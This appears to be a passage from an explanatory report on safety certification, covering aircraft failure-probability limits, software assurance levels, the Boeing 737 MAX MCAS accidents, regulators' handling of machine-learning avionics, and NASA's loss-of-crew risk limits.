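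A pair of channels is also less reliable on longer flights. On a ten-hour flight, each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, so both fail on one flight in 100 million. That is 10⁻⁹ per hour, ten times the rate for the one-hour flight.

#### Failures that nobody notices

A backup can fail without anyone noticing, which engineers call a latent failure. If channel 2 can fail this way and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours, there is about a 1 in 100 chance that it is dead by the last flight before the test. The chance of losing both channels in an hour has then risen from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷.

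Until recently, US rules did not prevent approval of an aircraft in which a latent failure and one further failcould together cause a catastrophe. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since 26 September 2024, closed most of that gap, and EASA had made a similar change in 2020. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures where practical. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the latent failure must have a probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. Once the latent failure has occurred, the second failure must still be "remote", meaning a probability of about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

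An example in the FAA's guidance shows that a design can meet the main limit and still fail these. On a flight of two and a half hours, a visible failure has a probability of 2.5 in 10 million. A hidden failure, which mechanics look for every 1,000 hours, has a probability of 4 in 1,000. Both are present on one flight in a billion, or 0.4 in a billion per hour, which is within the main limit. The design still fails because the hidden failure's probability exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000, so a manufacturer can no longer make up for a weak safeguard with a very strong one.

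### Why software gets a level instead of a rate

The fault tree requires a failure rate for every component, but software has no usable one. Software failures are design errors, and by the rule of three, no practical test could demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers cannot test every case either, and the FAA notes that it may be impossible even to determine all the possible states of a complex system.

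Regulators therefore control how engineers develop the software. The FAA calls this development assurance, which is planned work that gives adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Engineers assign an assurance level from A, the strictest, to E based on the harm an error could do, and the level determines the amount of work.

Two industry standards govern the process. ARP4754B, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the aircraft and its systems. Engineers first do a functional hazard assessment, in which they list what each function of the aircraft does, imagine it failing or acting wrongly, and classify the result by severity. The worst result sets the function's level, which then passes down to the software and electronics that perform the function. DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA, sets out what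 the software team must do at each level.

| Level | Worst result of an error | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement of this kind |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

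To illustrate the last column, suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is airborne and its speed is low. At level C, one test that sounds the warning is enough to exercise the warning statement. At level B, the team also needs a test in which the warning stays silent. At level A, it needs at least three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the airborne condition true, and one with only the low-speed condition true. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the level C test would miss the mistake, but the level A tests would catch it.

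Besides testing, the objectives include reviews, records of every change, and links from each requirement to the code that implements it. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must carry out more of the checks. The system's design can justify a lower level. If a catastrophe requires errors in two functions that were developed independently, rather than copied from one program, ARP4754B permits level B for both, or level A for one and level C for the other.

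An assurance level is evidence of careful work, and DO-178C warns against treating it as a failure rate. The permitted probability is a hundred times lower for catastrophic failures than for hazardous ones, while the number of objectives rises only from 69 to 71. Nobody has shown that two more objectives and some extra independent checks make software a hundred times less likely to fail. When a manufacturer writes that a flight control system meets 10⁻⁹, the figure usually describes the hardware, and the case for the software rests on its assurance level.

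The method's service record is the best evidence that it works. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial aircraft crash on record has been blamed on a failure of software certified under DO-178. This is impressive, given how much flying such software has done. But "failure" here means that the program departed from its requirements. If the requirements are dangerous, a program can pass every test and crash the aircraft by following them. ARP4754B calls for engineers to check that requirements are complete and correct, but that check depends on how well they understand the hazard.

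Learned components fit this method poorly because nobody can trace their behaviour line by line to a requirement. EASA lists adapting assurance methods to AI among the main challenges for aviation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. In both crashes, conventional software received false data from one sensor and responded as its designers had specified.

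The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward. When the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air, the engines tended to push the nose up and changed how the controls felt. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to offset this. When a sensor showed too steep an angle during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had one of these sensors on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight.

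#### How Boeing classified the hazard

In its functional hazard assessment, Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. Boeing based this classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement and respond within about four seconds, first by pulling back on the control column and trimming the aircraft. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser and switch off its electric motor.

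If the condition had been classified as catastrophic, its permitted probability would have been 10,000 times lower. Other protections also depended on the classification. The rules allow a single failure to cause a major condition, so Boeing could rely on one sensor. Under its current guidance, the FAA still accepts engineering judgement without a full calculation for many major conditions, but it normally expects a detailed safety analysis for catastrophic ones.

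During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so that the system would work at lower speeds, but Boeing kept the classification. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much safety depended on the pilots. If a sensor fault triggers MCAS once in 100,000 hours, the fault is within the limit for a major condition. If one crew in 100 then fails to recover, the aircraft crashes once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. To meet that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to recover.

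Neither regulator expects a manufacturer to calculate the probability of crew errors, because both consider this infeasible. They let the manufacturer assume that the pilots will take the required action if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. Before 2020, EASA's guidance was more explicit and let the manufacturer assign a probability of one to the correct response.

#### What the investigators found

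The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had tested its assumption. Boeing's engineers had moved the stabiliser in the simulator as MCAS would and watched how pilots reacted, but they had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause the movement. A false sensor reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and produces alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews in the accidents therefore had to work out what was wrong amid several warnings at once, while the test had covered only the stabiliser movement.

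Indonesia's accident investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter it enough. The aircraft's manuals did not describe MCAS, and the alert meant to warn that the two sensors disagreed did not work. The investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong, and that these assumptions led Boeing and the FAA to accept MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

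The same aircraft had had the same fault the day before. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The assumed response was therefore possible, but the next crew did not manage it. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. After they restored the power, MCAS activated again.

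A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function. A US House committee reported that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee also published a December 2018 FAA estimate that the fault, if uncorrected, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

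#### Would the right class have prevented the crashes?

If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, the design would have broken the single-failure rule however reliable the sensor was, so the correct severity class would have mattered more than its probability limit. The accidents strongly suggest that a strict threshold gives no protection when engineers misjudge severity. The frequency of the sensor faults was not surprising, since the limit for a major condition allows ten occurrences in a million flight hours.

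Besides the misjudgement, the Indonesian investigators blamed maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency, and the NTSB complained that the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to the pilots' performance. These criticisms do little to justify the classification, because a severity class has to hold for the crews and mechanics who will actually fly and maintain the aircraft, including those who are confused or make mistakes. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* includes guidance, written before the MAX accidents, warning that even well-trained, healthy and alert crews make errors. It adds that authorities had sometimes wrongly accepted designs that invited errors because they expected training to compensate.

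In its 2024 guidance, which followed an instruction from Congress, the FAA emphasises that manufacturers should document failure modes and the time pilots need to respond. They should check that the crew will recognise a warning and can act in time, and consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. Once they have made these checks, the FAA still lets them assume that the crew will take a reasonable action. Whether a failure is classed as major or catastrophic can therefore depend on a judgement about how the crew will respond, with no probability assigned to it.

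Boeing's correction limited what MCAS could do, rather than relying on a more reliable sensor or a faster pilot. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome its movement of the stabiliser with the control column. The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground.

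## Machine learning in aircraft: limits on how critical its task may be

MCAS was conventional software, so engineers could read its code to see exactly what it would do with a false sensor reading. Nobody can do this with a neural network, which turns inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output by multiplying and adding them with a large set of stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a collection of examples.

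Regulators apply the existing failure-rate limits to machine-learning components and restrict the tasks they may perform, rather than setting a separate failure rate for them. For now, EASA's guidance excludes these components from the two strictest assurance levels, A and B, which apply where an error could be catastrophic or hazardous.

### Why software assurance does not fit

Assurance for conventional software depends on tracing each written requirement to the code that implements it, and then to a test. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by the engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describes how a learned component breaks this tracing at every step.

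The requirements for a machine-learning system are mostly implicit in its training data. An engineer can write "find the runway", but thousands of labelled photographs determine what counts as a runway. If none of them shows a runway under snow, a requirement is missing, and no reviewer will find the gap by reading a document.

The weights can't be traced to requirements either. A reviewer can ask why a programmer wrote a particular line of code, but no single weight has a purpose to check against a specification.

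Measuring how much of the code the tests run also loses its value for a neural network, because every neuron (a unit that adds up its weighted inputs) takes part to some degree in every calculation. Testing with one photograph can therefore exercise 100 per cent of the network, yet the network may still produce a wrong result for the next photograph.

Developers also train a network on powerful computers and then move it to a small one on the aircraft, where differences in software or arithmetic can change its outputs slightly. Even so, a network responds consistently to similar inputs, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. The difficulty is predicting which inputs it will get wrong.

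### EASA's limit and the drafts that may replace it

Issue 2 of EASA's AI concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024), sets the general standard that introducing AI should create no more risk than using an equivalent traditional system. To support this, EASA asks for "learning assurance", which is planned work to find and correct errors in the data and training, and to show that the component performs well enough on inputs it has not seen.

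Developers must also define the operating domain and detect when inputs fall outside it. That is fairly easy for a few sensor values, since a program can check whether the temperature is between two limits. It is much harder for photographs, because no simple list of limits separates a normal view of a runway from an abnormal one.

EASA says it is excluding levels A and B at first because it has little operational experience with its own guidance and because there is no accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at those levels. It will revisit the limit as it gains experience. EASA also grades AI by how much authority it has, from assisting a person to acting without one. This scale is separate from the assurance levels, so an AI that only advises the pilot can still need a high assurance level if bad advice could lead to a crash.

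EASA can make the concept paper, which is not law, binding on a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aircraft, required applicants to meet every applicable objective in the paper's first issue. Permanent rules are still in preparation.

| Document | Date | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance for AI that assists or works with people; no learned items at level A or B | Published, not binding |
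| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Comments closed in March 2026 |
| Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper | June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Comments closed in August 2026 |
| Second rule proposal | Planned for 2026 | Will apply the general specifications to each area of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |

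It is not settled whether the final rules will keep the limit. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 2, which contains the limit. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the November proposal encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", which fits a cautious start. Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposal. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 (2026) describes a wider range of techniques and more autonomous systems but mentions no change to the permitted assurance levels.

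That draft may loosen the limit indirectly. A blog post about it, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes a "net safety benefit" rule. If an AI is shown to make operations safer overall, an EASA board could lower its required assurance level by one step, but not for the most catastrophic failures or below a set floor. This would move a level B function to level C, which is within the present limit.

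### From test errors to a failure probability

Even below levels A and B, a developer may have to show that a failure is rare enough. Issue 2 suggests nine steps for turning a network's test errors into a failure probability. The table applies them to a hypothetical landing aid for an airliner.

In the last minute of an approach, the aid's network looks for the runway in two camera images a second, or 120 per landing. A conventional program then updates the guidance on the pilot's display only when five images in a row agree. Misleading guidance counts as a major failure condition, and because it matters only during landing, its probability is limited to 1 in 100,000 per landing.

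| Step | In the landing aid |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the network's inputs and outputs, and the conventional processing around it | Images in, runway position out, then the five-image check |
| 2. List the failure modes | No runway found; runway shown in the wrong place |
| 3. Choose a metric and a first threshold for it | Share of images with a position more than 10 metres wrong; at most 1 per cent |
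| 4. Translate the metric into a failure probability | 0.6 per cent of 100,000 test images are wrong |
| 5. Estimate the generalisation gap and set a margin | About 0.4 percentage points |
| 6. Recalculate the probability with the margin | 1 per cent per image |
| 7. Work out how later processing changes it | Chance that five images in a row are wrong |
| 8. Find where errors are concentrated and reduce their effect | Low sun beyond the runway |
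| 9. Write the safety requirements | No guidance in low sun |

#### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the difference between the error rate on the developers' own data and the expected error rate on new inputs. EASA allows developers to bound it either from the complexity of the network or from tests on data kept out of training. For the second method, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

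error on new inputs ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of test images and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. With 100,000 images and a δ of 5 per cent, the margin is 0.39 percentage points, so the bound is about 1 per cent.

The formula assumes that the test images are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the images the system will process in service. One image from each of 100,000 approaches might qualify. If the developers instead filmed 833 approaches and used 120 images from each, the images from one approach would share the same light, weather and runway, so in the worst case the test set would contain only 833 independent examples. The margin would then grow to 4.2 percentage points and the bound to 4.8 per cent, although the number of images is almost the same.

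Even a correct bound on the error rate covers only the average over all inputs, and EASA tells developers to take this limitation into account. A model that meets a bound of 1 per cent could still have a far higher error rate at one west-facing runway every evening.

#### Why the errors cannot simply be multiplied

If each image had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, five in a row would all be wrong with probability 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. A run of five can start at any of 116 images in a landing, so the chance of misleading guidance would be about 1 in 86 million per landing, which would satisfy even the limit for a hazardous condition.

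But errors in successive images are rarely independent. The next table keeps the error rate at 1 per cent and changes only how the errors are distributed. It assumes that wrong results always match, so the five-image check does not catch them.

| Distribution of the wrong images | Misleading guidance, per landing | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each image is wrong independently | 1 in 86 million | 860 times lower |
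| After a wrong image, the next is wrong 90 per cent of the time | About 1 in 13 | About 8,000 times higher |
| Every image is wrong on 1 landing in 100, and none on the others | 1 in 100 | 1,000 times higher |

In the middle row, a burst of errors starts at about one image in 1,000, and two-thirds of bursts last five images or more. A landing of 120 images therefore has about 0.08 long bursts on average. The bottom row is less bad because the errors fall in a few landings, but those landings have no correct guidance.

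The per-image error rate therefore can't show whether the aid meets its limit. The developers need to count whole landings in which misleading guidance appears. By the rule of three, they need 300,000 landings without misleading guidance, in conditions as varied as those in service.

Step 8 can help only when the developers have discovered the cause. If low sun causes the bad landings, a conventional program can work out the sun's position from the time and the aircraft's location and heading, and switch the aid off when the sun appears too close to the runway. The pilot then knows the guidance is off, which is usually much less dangerous than believing wrong guidance.

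EASA acknowledges that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult and needs more investigation. It managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to look for practical methods, and has published the final report. Issue 2 also asks developers to record data in service and compare it with their original assumptions. For the landing aid, this could reveal that airports had changed their runway lights and that the images no longer resembled the test set.

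### The FAA's route: one application at a time

The FAA started with individual products rather than general guidance. When an applicant proposes something that existing rules don't cover, the applicant and the FAA agree on acceptable evidence in a document called an issue paper. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, begins with low-criticality uses and with "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed after approval, rather than "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It suggests gaining experience with experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

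Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, provided an early test of this route with its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. The function uses a small neural network in place of a calculation that needs much more computing. Collins deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so an error has at most a minor effect, and the function needs only level D.

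Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA approved an issue paper that accepts this kind of evidence for the function under several of its equipment standards. The approval covers the method of showing compliance, not a finished product. It also provides little evidence that the method would be adequate at stricter levels, because the method has not been used for functions where a wrong answer could injure anyone.

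EASA and the FAA differ over the evidence they prefer as well as the order of work. EASA's learning assurance relies heavily on how developers collect data and train the network. The FAA has told industry it is concerned about too much emphasis on process and too little on the finished network. It expects applicants to set requirements for the network's properties, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

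The FAA's position has some merit because learning assurance does not yet have the service record that supports conventional software assurance, which makes measurements of the network itself more valuable. However, those measurements have the weaknesses shown by the landing aid, and careful control of the data is one of the few ways to find out whether a test set represents real flights. Regulators have good reason to ask for both, though Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated approval work could make the technology too expensive to introduce. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports that leaders of the two agencies will regularly review certification routes and flight deck automation together.

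### The joint standard and the first products

A joint standard would let both regulators accept the same evidence, as they do with DO-178C for software. A committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been developing one since 2019 as ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to an FAA meeting, describes a first edition that covers only networks trained on labelled examples before installation. Developers may not use it for items above level C. Members have not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

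The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee plans a second edition covering more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Background documents on reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027, so a standard for it probably won't come soon.

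Products have also been slow to reach certification. The Swiss company Daedalean developed PilotEye, which uses cameras to warn pilots of other aircraft, birds and parachutes. Daedalean had planned to certify it at level C in 2023, followed in 2024 by a level B system that could land an aircraft in an emergency. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* reported that regulators had completed two of four audits and that the company expected approval by the end of the year. The pilots' association AOPA described PilotEye as still going through certification that October, and neither regulator appears to have announced an approval since.

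Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that another candidate for the first European approval is a system that warns pilots when they are likely to run off the end of the runway. Both systems issue warnings, and the pilot still flies the aircraft.

### Guarding a learned component with a conventional monitor

Engineers might work around the limit by pairing the learned component with a conventional monitor that rejects its dangerous outputs. ARP4754B allows independently developed functions to have different assurance levels, so the monitor would be assigned level A and the learned component level C.

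It is unclear how far EASA would accept this. Under Issue 2, developers are to use ARP4754B to assign levels down to the learned component as a whole, which seems to leave room for such a pair, but they may not reduce the level of separate items inside the component. Bezzecchi and colleagues read the restriction more broadly, writing that a component does not get a lower level merely because it is part of a larger system.

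Whatever the rules permit, the monitor has a demanding job. Suppose that the invented landing aid now steers the aircraft, so that wrong guidance would be catastrophic, and that the developers have shown wrong guidance on no more than 1 landing in 10,000. The chance of a crash is

P(crash) = P(wrong guidance) × P(monitor misses it, given that the guidance is wrong)

To meet a limit of 1 in a billion per landing, the monitor may miss no more than 1 wrong output in 100,000. It must achieve this rate in the conditions where the network actually makes errors. A monitor with its own camera might miss only 1 error in 100,000 in good light, but miss 1 in 10 of the network's actual errors because the same low sun dazzles both cameras. The chance of a crash would then be 1 in 100,000 per landing, 10,000 times the limit. EASA therefore tells developers to check that the errors of supposedly independent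 items are uncorrelated. Two networks trained on the same photographs would be a poor choice because they are likely to fail in the same situations.

The monitor has to catch the error and act while the aircraft can still recover, and it needs a safe system to switch to, such as a conventional autopilot that can fly a go-around. It also can't be too sensitive, because each false alarm causes another go-around, and an aircraft that rejects every approach in fog may run short of fuel.

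The monitor must not fail unnoticed either. Under the 2024 US rule, if the monitor could stay broken for more than one flight, the learned component could fail no more than about once per 100,000 flight hours. Assuming one landing per flight hour, the landing aid fails ten times as often, so the monitor would need a reliable self-test before every flight.

A conventional monitor works best when recognising a bad answer is easier than finding a good one. Choosing a cruise altitude is such a task, because a few lines of code can reject a level above the aircraft's ceiling. Landing is harder to monitor, because satellite navigation precise enough to check every output of the camera system would also reduce the need for the camera. A coarser check can still be useful. On a runway 45 metres wide, satellite positions accurate to 5 metres would reveal guidance that led towards the grass, even if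 they were not accurate enough for the landing itself.

There may be no monitor for missed detections. If PilotEye overlooks a glider without a transponder, conventional traffic equipment that relies on transponders can't correct the omission. Detecting such aircraft is one of the main reasons to install the cameras.

### Caution and its cost

The main argument for excluding levels A and B is that no accepted method can show that a learned component fails dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. The landing aid is an example of how easily a calculation can appear to do so. Testing can't demonstrate such a rate for conventional software either, but the process used to assure that software has a track record in service.

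The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as considering "black box" systems, whose inputs and decisions people cannot understand or track, unsuitable for such applications. This test is stricter than a limit on failure rate because a network with an excellent record could still fail it.

One argument against the limit is that a regulator that considers only the harm a system does when it fails ignores the accidents it prevents. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, insists that AI cannot lower safety expectations, but also says that some applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention finding casualties in difficult conditions and helping helicopters avoid unforeseen obstacles.

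Many of those benefits do not need level A or B. PilotEye, a level C product, has spent years in certification for reasons unrelated to the ban on higher levels. Agreeing faster on evidence for levels C and D would probably improve safety more in the near term than lifting the ban.

The limit matters more for systems that take control, such as the emergency landing system Daedalean once planned for level B. Suppose the only pilot of a small aircraft becomes incapacitated once in 10 million flight hours, and the aircraft then always crashes. A learned system that landed safely 95 per cent of the time would prevent 0.95 crashes per 10 million hours. If it also took control wrongly once in a million hours, and pilots failed to recover one time in 10, it would cause one crash per 10 million hours and cancel the benefit.

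If a passenger had to press a button to activate the landing system, and conventional hardware kept it disconnected until then, wrong activation could become very rare. The system would then be worth having even though it failed on 1 landing in 20. A "net safety benefit" rule could take this into account, whereas a ban based only on the severity of failure does not. The rule would depend on good evidence of how many accidents the system prevents and how many it causes, and developers have a strong incentive to be optimistic about the number prevented.

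## Crewed spacecraft: NASA's limits on the chance of losing a crew

NASA limits the total chance of losing a crew over a whole mission, whereas aviation regulators limit each catastrophic failure condition separately. NASA defines "loss of crew" as death or permanently disabling injury of one or more crew members. The limit is 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission to the International Space Station, and 1 in 30 for the first two Moon landings of the Artemis programme. No spacecraft has flown often enough for engineers to measure such probabilities from its accidents, so they have to calculate them.

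### How the calculation works

The method is called probabilistic risk assessment. NASA's *PRA Overview* (2016) reduces it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is (and how uncertain that figure is), and what the consequences would be. Analysts write each possible accident as a scenario, a chain of events that starts with a fault and ends with the crew safe or lost. An event tree follows the chain forwards. The invented example below starts with debris hitting a spacecraft's heat shield.

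```
Debris seriously damages the heat shield (1 in 100)
├── Inspection misses the damage (10%): crew lost at re-entry
└── Inspection finds the damage (90%)
    ├── Repair or rescue fails (2%): crew lost
    └── Repair or rescue works (98%): crew survives
```

P(loss) = 0.01 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.00118, or about 1 in 850

Analysts use fault trees, like the one for pitch control, to estimate the probability of each event, then add up the probabilities of all the scenarios that end in a loss. They seldom know any input precisely, so they give each one a range. A computer then repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges, which produces a spread of possible totals.

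NASA compares the mean of that spread with its limit. Suppose analysts think it 90 per cent likely that a spacecraft's true risk is 1 in 1,000, and 10 per cent likely that it is 1 in 50. The mean is 0.0029, or 1 in 345, so the spacecraft meets a limit of 1 in 270 even though there is a 10 per cent chance that its true risk is about five times that limit.

NASA's most thorough risk assessment covered the Space Shuttle, with contributions from nearly 200 engineers, astronauts and other specialists. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, puts the mean chance of losing the crew at 1 in 85 per flight, with a 90 per cent range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. Five scenarios accounted for two-thirds of that risk.

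| Scenario | Chance per flight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Micrometeoroids or orbital debris hit the orbiter | 1 in 277 | 31% |
| A main engine fails catastrophically | 1 in 652 | 13% |
| Debris shed during ascent hits the heat shield | 1 in 840 | 10% |
| The crew makes an error during entry | 1 in 1,220 | 7% |
| A solid rocket motor fails catastrophically | 1 in 1,530 | 6% |

A breakdown like this is useful even if the total is wrong, because managers can use it to decide where to spend money. About 86 per cent of the risk came from accidents that began during ascent or in orbit, but 53 per cent of it came from accidents that would kill the crew only during entry. Many of these accidents therefore left time to find the damage and respond, and NASA had added inspection, repair and rescue plans after losing *Columbia*.

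### What the Shuttle estimates missed

NASA lost two crews in 135 Shuttle flights. In 1986 hot gas leaked past a seal in one of *Challenger*'s solid rocket boosters and ruptured the fuel tank. In 2003 *Columbia* broke up during re-entry because a piece of foam had punctured its wing at launch. Estimates of the risk had varied enormously.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) compared other predictions with NASA's later reconstruction of the risk in *Developing Probabilistic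 Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

| Source of the figure | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|
| Wiggins analysis, early in the programme | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Weatherwax analysis, early in the programme | 1 in 35 |
| Management, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100 |
| Limited risk assessment of 1998 | 1 in 234 |
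| NASA's reconstruction for the first flight | 1 in 12 |
| Actual record | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 |

The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million by the managers' estimate and 39 per cent by the engineers'.

Hamlin (2011) made the reconstruction in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, using the late risk model and 30 years of flight experience to work out the actual risk at earlier dates. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers, and then fell in steps after the accidents. Benjamin and colleagues report that total risk also rose, by about 80 per cent, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris hit the orbiter.

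*Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight. If the risk was 1 in 12 throughout, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 12 per cent, so NASA was lucky, but not extremely lucky. By the rule of three, those 24 successes showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 8. They were no evidence that it was as low as 1 in 100,000.

The reconstruction is also an estimate. Hamlin and colleagues knew which scenarios had killed crews, and hindsight can exaggerate how likely those scenarios were. They found that their figure of 1 in 85 agreed closely with the flight record, but this is weak support because two losses in 135 flights are compatible with a constant risk per flight anywhere from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

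A risk assessment covers only the scenarios its analysts thought of, at the severity they assigned. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the real risk before *Challenger*'s last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time. The ratio was about three for early Atlas rockets and about ten for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family. For Delta it was close to one, because its designers had started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Across these vehicles, the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers removed each danger after it appeared.

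### The commercial crew requirement

When NASA began paying companies to carry its astronauts to the station, its *CCTS Certification Requirements* (2010) capped the mean probability of loss of crew at 1 in 270 for a 210-day station mission, 1 in 1,000 for the ascent and 1 in 1,000 for the entry. A spacecraft exactly at the ascent and entry limits could have a risk of about 1 in 590 in orbit before exceeding the limit for the whole mission.

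In a Boing Boing interview (2011), NASA's Ed Mango explained that the agency set separate limits so that a company could not use an excellent ascent to justify weaker protection on the way down. He said the 1 in 270 was mainly due to the risk of micrometeoroids and debris hitting the spacecraft over 210 days. He gave 1 in 500 each for ascent and entry, but these add up to 1 in 250, more than the 1 in 270 allowed for the whole mission, so the figures in the requirements make better sense.

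NASA later divided the responsibility for meeting the limit. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2015) records a change meant to make the limit measure how well the design itself withstands debris. Under the 2017 edition, the company must show that the chance of losing the crew is no more than 1 in 200 without help from the station, and no more than 1 in 500 for ascent and entry combined. Measures such as inspecting the heat shield at the station must then cut the 1 in 200 risk by about a quarter, to 1 in 270.

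The calculation covers the time from when the crew boards until it leaves the spacecraft after landing. It counts only faults that start in the company's own vehicle. It excludes a fire that starts on the station, for example, so an astronaut's total risk over the 210 days is higher than the figure. The calculation also includes the chance of rescue. If damage prevents the spacecraft from returning, the analysts assume that a rescue mission is 97 to 99 per cent effective, before allowing for the rescue craft's own re-entry. NASA had not finalised its rescue plans when it wrote this.

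Both companies struggled to meet NASA's limit. Fox Business' *NASA's Latest Capsules Expected to Pose Greater Risks Transporting Astronauts* reported that the new capsules would fall well short of an early hope of being ten times safer than the Shuttle. In May 2020, before the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Crew Dragon, NASA announced that the spacecraft met the limit of a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew, with operational controls counted. SpaceNews compared this with an estimated 1 in 90 for the Shuttle when it retired, which makes Crew Dragon three times safer per mission.

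The two astronauts on that flight, Bob Behnken and Doug Hurley, considered more than the number when deciding to fly. Behnken told reporters that they "dig a little bit deeper" than the overall statistics. He was comfortable because he had spent more than five years in the programme and understood the design trade-offs. Hurley called the figure one factor among many. All of Anderson's respondents wanted the same kind of involvement in any AI they would fly with.

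In 2017, Bill Gerstenmaier, then NASA's head of human exploration, warned that designers could game the calculated chance of losing a crew by making changes that lower it but complicate the spacecraft. An extra valve, for example, may prevent a failure included in the calculation but introduce another that was left out. He still used the number because he had no better method.

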